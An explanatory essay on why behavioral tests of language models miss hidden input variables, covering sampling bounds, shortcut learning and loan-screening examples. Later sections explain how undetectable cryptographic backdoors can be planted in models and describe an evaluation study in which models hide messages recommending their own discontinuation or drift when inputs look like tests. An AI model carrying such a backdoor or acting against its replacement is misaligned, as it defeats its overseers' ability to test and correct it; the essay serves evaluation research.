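# Choosing which input variables to vary when testing a language model whose relevant features are unknown

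## How can an evaluation pass because it varied the wrong things?

A behavioral evaluation tests an AI model using only its inputs and outputs. The evaluator writes a set of inputs, runs the model being tested (the target model) on them and checks whether each output is acceptable. For instance, to test whether a chatbot refuses requests for bomb-making instructions, an evaluator can send it a few hundred such requests and count the refusals. Researchers and companies use the same method to check whether language models give sound medical advice or treat loan applicants alike.

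A model's output may depend on a text's topic, length, tone, spelling, names, dates, sentence structure or many other properties. Nobody can test every possible input, so the evaluator varies a few of these properties and keeps the others fixed. If the model behaves badly only when one of the fixed properties changes, the evaluation passes and the model fails in use. Evaluators can't easily rule this out in advance, because training a model does not produce a list of the properties it responds to.

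### Factors, levels and what stays fixed

Most of the terms for this problem come from statistics and software testing. An input variable is any property that can differ between inputs, such as the applicant's name in a loan application. A factor is an input variable that the evaluator varies on purpose, and its levels are the settings it can take. Clemson University's *Factors and Levels*, a page on software testing, gives an example in which the factor is the state of an electric motor and the levels are on and off.

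In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 language models to score applications for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. The applicants varied in gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two levels of each, for a total of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 profiles. Every model scored every profile ten times. All 32 applicants earned $50,000 a year and had a credit score of 680. A degree raised the average score by 1.54 points, Black applicants scored 0.94 points above White ones, and women scored 0.53 points above men.

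Keeping the finances fixed makes those differences interpretable. But the template also fixed how the applications were written. Every application was a short third-person description followed by a bulleted list, with the attributes always in the same order. None was a rambling letter full of slang, so the ratings can't show how the models would treat an applicant who writes that way. If tone affects any of the 18 models, it is a hidden variable, which is an input variable that influences the target model's behavior but is not among the evaluator's factors.

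### Reliance and minimal pairs

A model relies on a variable if its output changes when that variable changes and everything else stays the same. A model that approves a loan for "Emily" and refuses an otherwise identical application from "Lakisha" relies on the name.

A cue can correlate with the labels in a model's training data without the model relying on it. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for training models to recognize contradictions, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this alone doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word. To find out, they edited such cues out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. Of ten cues that correlated with the labels, BERT, an older language model, relied on nine, while RoBERTa,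 a closely related model trained on the same collection, relied on six. So a list of cues that mattered for one model is only a starting point for testing another.

Those edits produce minimal pairs, which are two inputs meant to differ in only one variable. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models on pairs from a grammar benchmark, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. On two grammar tasks, the words that decide which sentence is right accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity within a pair. Some of the difference naturally falls on other words, because changing one word also changes which words the model expects next. Still, the researchers' warning about confirmation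 bias is fair. Testers who see the right answer tend to assume that the model used the feature they had in mind.

The two inputs in a minimal pair are meant to differ in only one thing, but they may differ in more, because it is hard to change one thing at a time in ordinary language. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, had a language model rewrite patients' messages in a more dramatic tone. The rewrites were also longer on average, by about 15% in one dataset and 10% in the other, so an effect of tone could partly be an effect of length. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, told two models to rewrite consumer complaints in different styles while preserving every fact. Two other models then checked a sample of one model's rewrites. One checker flagged factual changes that could matter to the decision in 3.3% of the sample, and the other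 did so in 11.7%.

### A loan-screening model that passes every test

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model's one flaw is that it rejects applications it should accept when the text is both informal and long. The testers don't know this. They worry about discrimination and careless spelling, so they vary six factors with two levels each: gender, ethnicity, age, religion, city and typos. For each of the 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations, they write an application that the model should accept, always in short, formal prose. The model accepts all 64.

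In deployment, 20% of applications are informal and 10% are long. These properties are independent of each other and of whether the application is sound, so the model rejects the 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of sound applications that are both informal and long.

| Text of the application | Share of sound applications in use | Number of the 64 tests | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and formal | 72% | 64 | Accept |
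| Short and informal | 18% | 0 | Accept |
| Long and formal | 8% | 0 | Accept |
| Long and informal | 2% | 0 | Reject |

The testers correctly found that, for short, formal applications, none of the six factors changes the decision, alone or in any combination. They would be wrong to extend that result to the other 28% of applications. Repeating the 64 tests a thousand times would still produce no failures, because every run stays in the top row of the table. If the testers also vary tone but keep the texts short, or vary length but keep the prose formal, all 128 tests pass. Failures appear only when they vary both tone and length, in 64 of 256 tests.

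JMP's *Key Concepts for Design of Experiments* defines an interaction as a case where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Tone and length interact here, because informal wording gets a long application rejected but doesn't affect the decision on a short one. A tester who suspects that the model relies on tone, and checks with a minimal pair of short applications, will see two acceptances and may wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter.

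The loan model is invented, and real models rarely follow such a clear rule, but a model could plausibly respond to informal wording. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models graded mathematics, programming and essays, and they penalized informal language most heavily in all three subjects, despite instructions to the contrary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected a casually worded request for a $73,937 vacation loan and approved a formally worded version. The formal version also mentioned the applicant's family, so the two requests are not quite a minimal pair.

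Priest's results are a reason not to overstate this. Three decision systems judged consumer complaints in 36 writing styles imitating people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. On 1,000 fresh complaints, the rate of monetary remedies differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between the age, education or class groups, and changes to relevant facts affected the systems 49 to 387 times as much as style did. Yet two style versions of the same complaint led to different monetary decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the one system where Priest broke down the variation, the imitated persona explained only an estimated 1.6% of it. Most of the rest came from the particular paraphrase, the model that wrote it, the order of the answer options and noise. When decisions change this often between paraphrases, an evaluator could have trouble detecting a systematic 2% failure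 like the loan model's, particularly by comparing only group averages.

### Shortcut learning

Many of these unwanted dependencies arise in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups the known cases as "shortcuts", which it defines as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. The model relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data, and nothing in that data forces it to use the intended feature instead.

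Two of their historical cases show how this misleads a tester. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. In the other case, which one of the authors heard from a colleague in the early 1990s, rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, even though their color vision is poor. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odor.

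Ordinary testing does not catch such cases. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) explains that in fake news and sarcasm detection, where the shortcut was text length, the shortcut is equally present in both parts, so a model that uses it scores well on both. A held-out test set guards against a different fault, memorization of the training examples.

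In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. They trained several sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on facts, with each type of fact always in its own template. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual template. It still gave the original answer 93% of the time when the researchers kept the template but replaced key words with their opposites, so that the original answer no longer fit. When they put the facts into a template that belonged to another type, accuracy fell to 40%. An evaluation that varied the facts but kept each one in its usual template would have found only the 94% accuracy.

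In Shaib and colleagues' most memorable example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this isn't typical. When random words filled the pattern, the largest OLMo-2 gave the expected answer only 13% of the time. The evidence for commercial models is also weaker. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the instructions, GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.69 to 0.36 when the template was unfamiliar. But the researchers could not confirm what GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which probably caused part of the drop.

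### Three kinds of ignorance

Evaluators can miss a failure because of three different gaps in what they know, and each gap calls for a different remedy.

In the mildest case, the evaluators list the right variable but don't test it at the level that causes harm. Conversation length is an obvious variable to include when testing a chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that recent models were close to perfect on the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content, and introduced a harder set with many rounds of conversation. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was evidently considering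 conversation length, but the failures seem to have occurred in very long conversations. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

Combinatorial testing takes a list of factors and their levels and builds a compact set of tests in which every pair or triple of levels from different factors occurs together at least once. This catches harmful combinations that testers would otherwise skip, but only if the list includes the harmful levels.

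Evaluations miss more when people could easily name a variable but nobody lists it. This happened in the loan example and with the rats, since the experimenters knew what a smell was. Audits of medical language models had mostly changed patients' demographic attributes, directly or through cues in the text, before Gourabathina and colleagues also varied tone, typos and spacing. Averaged over four models and two datasets, a dramatic tone shifted advice on whether patients should manage their condition themselves by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for swapping the patient's gender. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but tone clearly belonged on the list. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did in response to gender and language style. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often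 test such models on medical exam questions and then use them for tasks "pretty far from that".

Leaving out a variable can even reverse an evaluation's conclusion. The models Chupilkin tested rated applicants higher, on average, when the text called them Black. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) varied the dialect instead of stating the race, and found prejudice that earlier studies of overt racism had not looked for. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but an evaluator who varied only the stated race could have reported that the models did not disadvantage Black applicants.

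Three approaches are meant mainly to find variables the tester hasn't listed. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score that estimates its contribution to the output, which may draw the tester's attention to a phrase nobody thought to change. Automated red-teaming uses a program, usually another language model, to search for inputs on which the target model misbehaves. It needs no list of variables, but someone has to work out what the failing inputs have in common. Hidden-variable discovery tries to identify the variables themselves. In one version, a language model proposes candidate variables to test. This method has found unlisted biases in loan and hiring decisions.

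The hardest variables to cover are those that people have no ready name for. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that use high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye, which no expert would list as factors. Syntactic templates are a close equivalent in text. A linguist can write one as a string of grammatical tags, but a loan officer drawing up a test plan would be unlikely to think of it. The version of hidden-variable discovery that examines the target model's internal computations is aimed at this gap, because the search doesn't have to start with a variable someone has already named. Whoever finds such a pattern still has to describe it well enough to write inputs that vary it.

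## What can testing reveal about variables that nobody has listed?

No number of tests can show the effect of a variable that has the same value in all of them. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 75 harmful requests in English to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model. A small classifier model labeled none of the answers unsafe. Gaikwad then machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were labeled unsafe. No native speakers checked the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

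Fifty of the requests stood alone, and the other 25 came with a passage of background text. In English, neither kind produced any unsafe answers. In the other five languages together, the standalone requests produced unsafe answers 4.4% of the time, and those with background text 19.2% of the time. A tester who worked only in English would have missed the effect of language and concluded that the background text was harmless.

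### Why more tests do not help

A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose a model scores loan applications by the formula

score = a + b·x + c·z + d·x·z

Here x is a factor, such as which of two names the applicant has, and z is tone, with 0 for formal and 1 for informal. If every test is formal, z is always 0 and the last two terms vanish. Testers can then measure a and b as precisely as they like, but any values of c and d fit the results equally well, so statisticians say that c and d are not identified. The measured effect of the name, b, applies only to formal applications. In informal ones the effect is b + d, which could be much larger or have the opposite sign.

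The bank in the earlier example has the same difficulty. Its model rejects sound applications that are both informal and long, but on the 64 short, formal tests it behaves exactly like a flawless model. No analysis of those 64 outputs can show which of the two models the bank has. The testers would need different inputs, or evidence other than the outputs.

Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. Gaikwad cites a 2020 study in which the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Calibrating on more light-skinned people would have made the readings more precise for that group without exposing the error.

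### Fixing, randomizing and sampling

Instead of keeping tone and length fixed, the bank's testers could set them at random in each test, or take whatever tone and length occur in real applications. If each test has probability p of showing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For the loan model, this gives very different numbers:

| How the testers get their applications | Chance of exposing the flaw | Needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
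|---|---|---|
| Write them all in short, formal prose | 0% per test | No number is enough |
| Set tone and length by two coin flips | 25% per test | 11 tests |
| Draw sound applications from real use | 2% per test | 149 tests |
| Draw real applications and rewrite each in both tones | 10% per pair | 29 pairs |

Setting tone and length by coin flip finds the flaw in the fewest tests, but testers can do this only if they have already thought of those variables. Drawing applications from real use takes more tests but requires no list, because real applications already vary in tone, length, sentence structure and properties that have no name. Even with their original budget of 64 tests, the bank's testers would have had a 73% chance of catching the flaw if they had used sound applications from real use.

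Rewriting real applications in both tones is a useful compromise. The testers need to suspect that tone matters, but they don't need to suspect the same of length, because about one in ten of the applications they draw will be long anyway.

Sampling takes more work than the table shows. The 149 applications must all be sound, because rejecting a bad application is not a failure. Someone therefore has to decide which applications the model should have accepted. If only half of incoming applications are sound, the testers need to collect about 300.

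### What experimenters have argued about control

Ronald Fisher argued in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) that an experimenter can never equalize every condition that might affect a result, because the list has no end. His example was a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had been poured first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so she has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right by guessing. The cups may also differ in temperature or strength, but the random order keeps those differences from being related to which was poured first, except by chance.

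Random assignment protects a comparison from unlisted variables, but it doesn't reveal what they are. People who test language models also need this protection less than Fisher did, because they can give a model the same letter under two different names, whereas he could give a plot of land only one fertilizer at a time. His advice on standardization is more relevant to them. He warned that a highly standardized experiment gives direct information only about its own narrow conditions, and he recommended varying several factors in one experiment.

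The psychologist Egon Brunswik took this further in the 1940s and 1950s. He complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations. In one study, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular times during her ordinary day and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik called this representative design because the situations represented those the person meets in daily life.

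Critics, including the psychologist Ernest Hilgard, objected that sampling natural situations gives up control over causes. Many things change together in such situations. If informal loan applications come mostly from young people typing on phones, a sample of real applications may show that the model rejects informal ones more often without showing whether tone, age or typing errors are responsible. The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to prefer fixed templates. A tester can sample real applications to find failures, then edit the failing ones one property at a time to find the cause.

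Herbert Clark applied the argument to language in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose an experiment finds that people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The usual statistical test treated the people as a sample from a population but the words as if they were the only ones of interest. A significant result therefore meant that new people would probably show the same difference on those 40 words, but researchers reported it as a fact about nouns and verbs in general. Clark proposed a stricter test, min F′, that accounts for variation among both people and words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that min F′ was very conservative when the words varied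 little, so it could miss real effects.

Evaluators of language models make Clark's mistake when they use the number of outputs as their sample size instead of the number of prompts. If they run 20 prompts 100 times each, the variance of the average score is V<sub>p</sub>/20 + V<sub>r</sub>/2,000, where V<sub>p</sub> is the variance between prompts and V<sub>r</sub> is the variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs per prompt reduce only the second term. Chupilkin's loan study has this weakness, because all 5,760 of its scores came from one template.

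Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) disputed Clark's remedy in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary, they argued that researchers often match words across conditions for properties such as frequency, or use the same words in every condition, instead of drawing them at random, and that this removes much of the bias that worried Clark. Minimal pairs reduce the same bias in tests of language models, because both versions of a letter share nearly all their wording. But matching makes the comparison fair only for the letters in the test, which may not resemble the ones that people will send.

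Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's criticism to tasks, instructions and laboratories in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2020). One of his examples was a replication of a study on whether describing a robber in words makes people worse at recognizing him. More than 2,000 people across many laboratories took part, and all of them watched the same video. The result was precise for that video but could not show how much the effect varied between videos.

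The psychologist Douglas Mook gave a respectable defense of narrow experiments in 1983. He argued that many of them are meant to test whether a theory's prediction holds under chosen conditions, so they don't need to resemble ordinary life. One well-made template may be enough for a tester who wants to know whether a name can sway a model at all. Mook's defense doesn't cover a claim that the model is safe to use, because that claim is about the inputs the model will receive in use.

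### What a clean sample shows

If the bank draws n sound applications at random from real use and the model accepts them all, the failure rate p could still be above zero. The highest plausible rate is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, is 5%. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 149 tests gives an upper bound of about 2%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

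The bound has 95% confidence, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what causes failures, so it is especially useful when the relevant variables are unknown. But it requires independent draws from the population of inputs the model will face, and a reliable way to recognize a failure.

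Gaikwad's results show how much a bound depends on the population tested. Zero unsafe answers in 75 English requests gives a bound of 3/75 = 4%. The observed rates in the other languages ran from 6.7% for Tagalog to 10.7% for Swahili and Bengali. The bound may well be correct for similar English requests, but it doesn't apply to users who write in Swahili. It also limits only the average failure rate. If 1% of users write in Swahili and the model fails all of them, those failures add only 1 percentage point to the overall rate.

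When a sample contains failures, the testers still have to work out the cause. The 149 loan applications would contain about three failures on average, all informal and long, but these would also share many other properties. If the testers record 100 irrelevant yes-or-no properties, each present in half of all applications, about 25 will match across all three failures by chance. The testers would then have to edit the applications to see which properties matter.

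### Estimating the failures not yet seen

Testers can also use a sample to estimate the probability that the next test will show a new type of failure. The estimate is f<sub>1</sub>/n, where f<sub>1</sub> is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once and n is the number of tests. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out this method, which Good published in 1953.

To see why this works, suppose that one of the n tests had come last. It would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other test had shown that kind, which is true of f<sub>1</sub>/n of the tests. For example, if 1,000 real applications produce 12 rejections of long, informal letters, five misread foreign incomes and three other kinds of failure that occur once each, the chance that the next application will show a new kind is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The testers still can't tell how many kinds remain, since there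 might be one with a probability of 0.3% or 300 much rarer ones.

Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. *STADS* treats each of these inputs as a caught animal and each behavior of the tested software, such as a route through its code, as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance of one. The first error would be a new species, so an error can't be more likely than a new species of any sort.

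Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL doesn't draw inputs independently. It builds new ones from earlier inputs that reached new code, so the chance of a discovery changes as it runs. The basic model also assumes that each input belongs to exactly one species, though Böhme describes another version for inputs that belong to several. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only failures that the testing software can recognize, and only inputs that the fuzzer would generate.

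Software can record which lines of code ran, but there is no equally obvious way to sort a language model's outputs into species. Someone has to decide whether 20 wrongly rejected applications are one species of failure or 20. For 1,000 tests, the Good-Turing estimate is zero if they are one species (f<sub>1</sub> = 0) and 2% if each is its own species (f<sub>1</sub> = 20). Testers who don't know which variables matter can easily sort the failures wrongly, so this estimate depends more on their knowledge than the rule of three does.

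### Conditions that a sample leaves out

Sampling can't reveal the effect of a condition that never occurs in the sample. If a model starts rejecting sound applications when the date is in 2028, applications from 2026 won't show it, even if the bank tests every one of them. The date is constant, or nearly constant, in those applications, just as tone was constant in the original 64 tests. A list works better than a sample here, because a tester who thinks of dates can type in a later one. A sample also leaves out products, slang and groups of users that appear after it was collected. A sample of real inputs can also mislead if the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test.

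Other conditions can occur but are so rare that random testing is unlikely to find them. If a failure affects one in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger is one particular string of ten lowercase letters and digits, there are 36<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.7 million billion, possibilities. Trying a million random strings a second, a tester would need about 350 years for the same 95% chance.

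Very rare failures may do little harm if they arise by accident, because few users encounter them. But if somebody knows the trigger and can use it at will, a bound on the failure rate among ordinary applications does not limit how often that person can cause a failure.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank checks it on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built the classifier so that any application can be approved with a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells these changes to applicants.

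The construction uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest trainer adds such a check to an ordinary classifier, treating one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added mechanism gives whatever decision the trainer wants. Otherwise, the original classifier decides.

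Finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would amount to forging a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding such an input is too. This applies to any way of choosing tests whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, including random samples, automated search and covering arrays, the compact test sets that combinatorial testing builds. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help the tester make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged.

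Someone who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, which this construction isn't designed to hide. Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor in two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, even from testers who can see every weight. In those networks, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of deeper networks. The backdoored networks are so close in distribution to honest ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Honest networks in this class also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them without the trainer's secret. The result requires a fixed random first layer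 and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences, so it does not cover language models in general.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The signature backdoor requires only the assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that nobody has proved that any such problem is hard. The backdoors that stay hidden when someone inspects the weights need more specific assumptions. One is that it is hard to find short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other is that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a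 few of many dimensions.

Several results from late 2026 are closely related to these assumptions. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially many steps in the number of variables, n. The new algorithm takes roughly 2<sup>O(n log log n/√log n)</sup> steps, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists. That is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, and the algorithm doesn't speed up all problems of this kind. One-way functions only need to resist polynomial-time attacks, so the refutation doesn't rule them out. A proof that P = NP would rule them out, because it would make every such function easy to reverse, but that question was still open in November, according to Computational Complexity's *Another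 Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

Anthropic published results on lattices on November 30. The main one is a quantum attack that is, in theory, much faster against certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. Goldwasser agrees in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that unstructured lattices are not weakened, though she has a stake in the matter because she co-founded an encryption company. The lattice backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, not specifically structured ones, so these findings do not undermine that assumption.

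On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods. If the weaknesses affect a particular signature scheme, a backdoor that uses it could become detectable. The general result would still hold, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function, and a trainer could switch to another scheme.

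### How far the impossibility result reaches

The signature backdoor needs a trainer who deliberately builds it. The proof doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident, and dependencies on tone or length are much easier to trigger in testing. The result also doesn't cover every deliberate attack. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it the same way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

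That helps a defender who already has triggered inputs, perhaps after an incident, but not a tester who has never seen one, because Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that one exists.

Users may sometimes be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can disrupt a trigger that depends on small changes. This works only if the attacker's changes are limited in size, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can weaken or remove some backdoors using only the model's inputs and outputs. Their methods draw on a technique that infers the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen ones. The technique requires the correct answers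 to have a suitable mathematical structure, which loan decisions probably lack.

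## How much do results depend on the factors that experts choose?

A list of factors chosen by experts can cover conditions that a sample of real inputs leaves out, such as future dates. But the results describe only the factors on the list, so they depend on how the experts chose them and what they left out.

### Where the lists come from

Some lists of what to test contain only problems that someone has already noticed. For example, Microsoft used to sell a service that labeled text as positive, negative or neutral. When customers or staff found a bug, the team behind the service fixed it and added new examples to its tests.

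*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more systematic list called CheckList. It names ten capabilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, typos and the order of events. Testers write up to three types of test for each capability. The first uses simple examples with known answers. The second makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. The third makes a change that should push the output in a known direction. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

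In an experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without a list of capabilities to test and found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating. Another six received a list with short descriptions of the capabilities and found an average of 5.5. The last six received both the list and software for generating examples and found an average of 6.2, so most of the improvement came from the list.

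CheckList acknowledged that it was still incomplete. In a five-hour session, Microsoft's team suggested variables that Ribeiro and colleagues hadn't considered, including text length and hashtags such as "#IHateYou". Listing a variable didn't ensure a good choice of levels, either. Microsoft already had a benchmark for negation, but its service misjudged 18.8% of sentences like "The food is not poor" and every sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". These systems are now obsolete, but testers still have to choose levels as well as variables.

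Experts can also collect factors from earlier research. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, did this for military systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. O'Brien suggests eight properties of the user's prompt and 18 of the documents, from jargon to the number of columns on a page. With only two levels each, these 26 factors have 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, combinations. O'Brien warns that testing such lists in full quickly becomes infeasible and advises evaluators to set priorities.

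### Twelve factors in 11 office scenarios

A theory can help set those priorities. In April 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study that started from the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. If language models act this way, they should misbehave more when someone plans to replace them or when their goals conflict with those of the people in charge.

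Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, chose six "strategic" factors on this basis and six others for comparison.

| Group | Factor | Levels | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the instructions give the model a goal |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | 2 | Whether the model's goal conflicts with people's plans |
| Strategic | Threat | 3 | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
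| Strategic | Action oversight | 2 | Whether people will review the model's actions |
| Strategic | Action efficacy | 2 | Whether misbehaving would achieve its purpose |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | 8 | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| Other | Misalignment instruction | 5 | From encouraging creativity to a detailed ban on misbehavior |
| Other | Independence instruction | 5 | From acting alone to deferring to humans |
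| Other | Reasoning instruction | 6 | How the model should think about its task |
| Other | Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Other | Date | 8 | From July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Other | Reasoning tag | 8 | The name of the tag that encloses the model's reasoning |

The researchers built 11 scenarios, which they call environments, in which a model can do something people would disapprove of. In one, a model sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a user asks a model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. They call such acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because the model may have an innocent reason for them.

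An environment that varies all 12 factors has about 7.4 million combinations of levels, far too many to test. The researchers therefore chose the level of each factor randomly and independently for every run, to estimate each factor's effect separately. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, about 2,500 per model in each environment. GPT-5 judged the runs and found an unsanctioned act in 21% of them.

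The researchers gave higher probability to levels that they expected to produce more unsanctioned acts, because such acts were otherwise rare. Goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, while each of the three instructions against unwanted behavior appeared in 5%.

### How the regression works

To estimate the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(b + c<sub>1</sub>(F<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>12</sub>(F<sub>12</sub>))</sup>)

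P is the probability of an unsanctioned act, and b sets the starting point for a given model and environment. F<sub>1</sub> is the level of the first factor in that run, and c<sub>1</sub>(F<sub>1</sub>) is the amount this level adds to the sum. Equivalently, the odds, P/(1 − P), equal e<sup>b + c<sub>1</sub>(F<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>12</sub>(F<sub>12</sub>)</sup>.

Suppose a goal conflict adds 0.69 to the sum. Since e<sup>0.69</sup> is about 2, the conflict doubles the odds (an odds ratio of 2). If the model misbehaves in 5% of runs without the conflict, the odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Doubling them gives 0.105, a probability of 0.105/1.105, or 9.5%. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise the probability to 67%. The researchers prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

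If a threat also doubles the odds, the formula implies that a threat and a conflict together multiply them by four, which raises a probability of 5% to 17%. The formula has no interaction terms, so if a threat doubled the odds without oversight but halved them with oversight, the regression could show almost no effect of threats.

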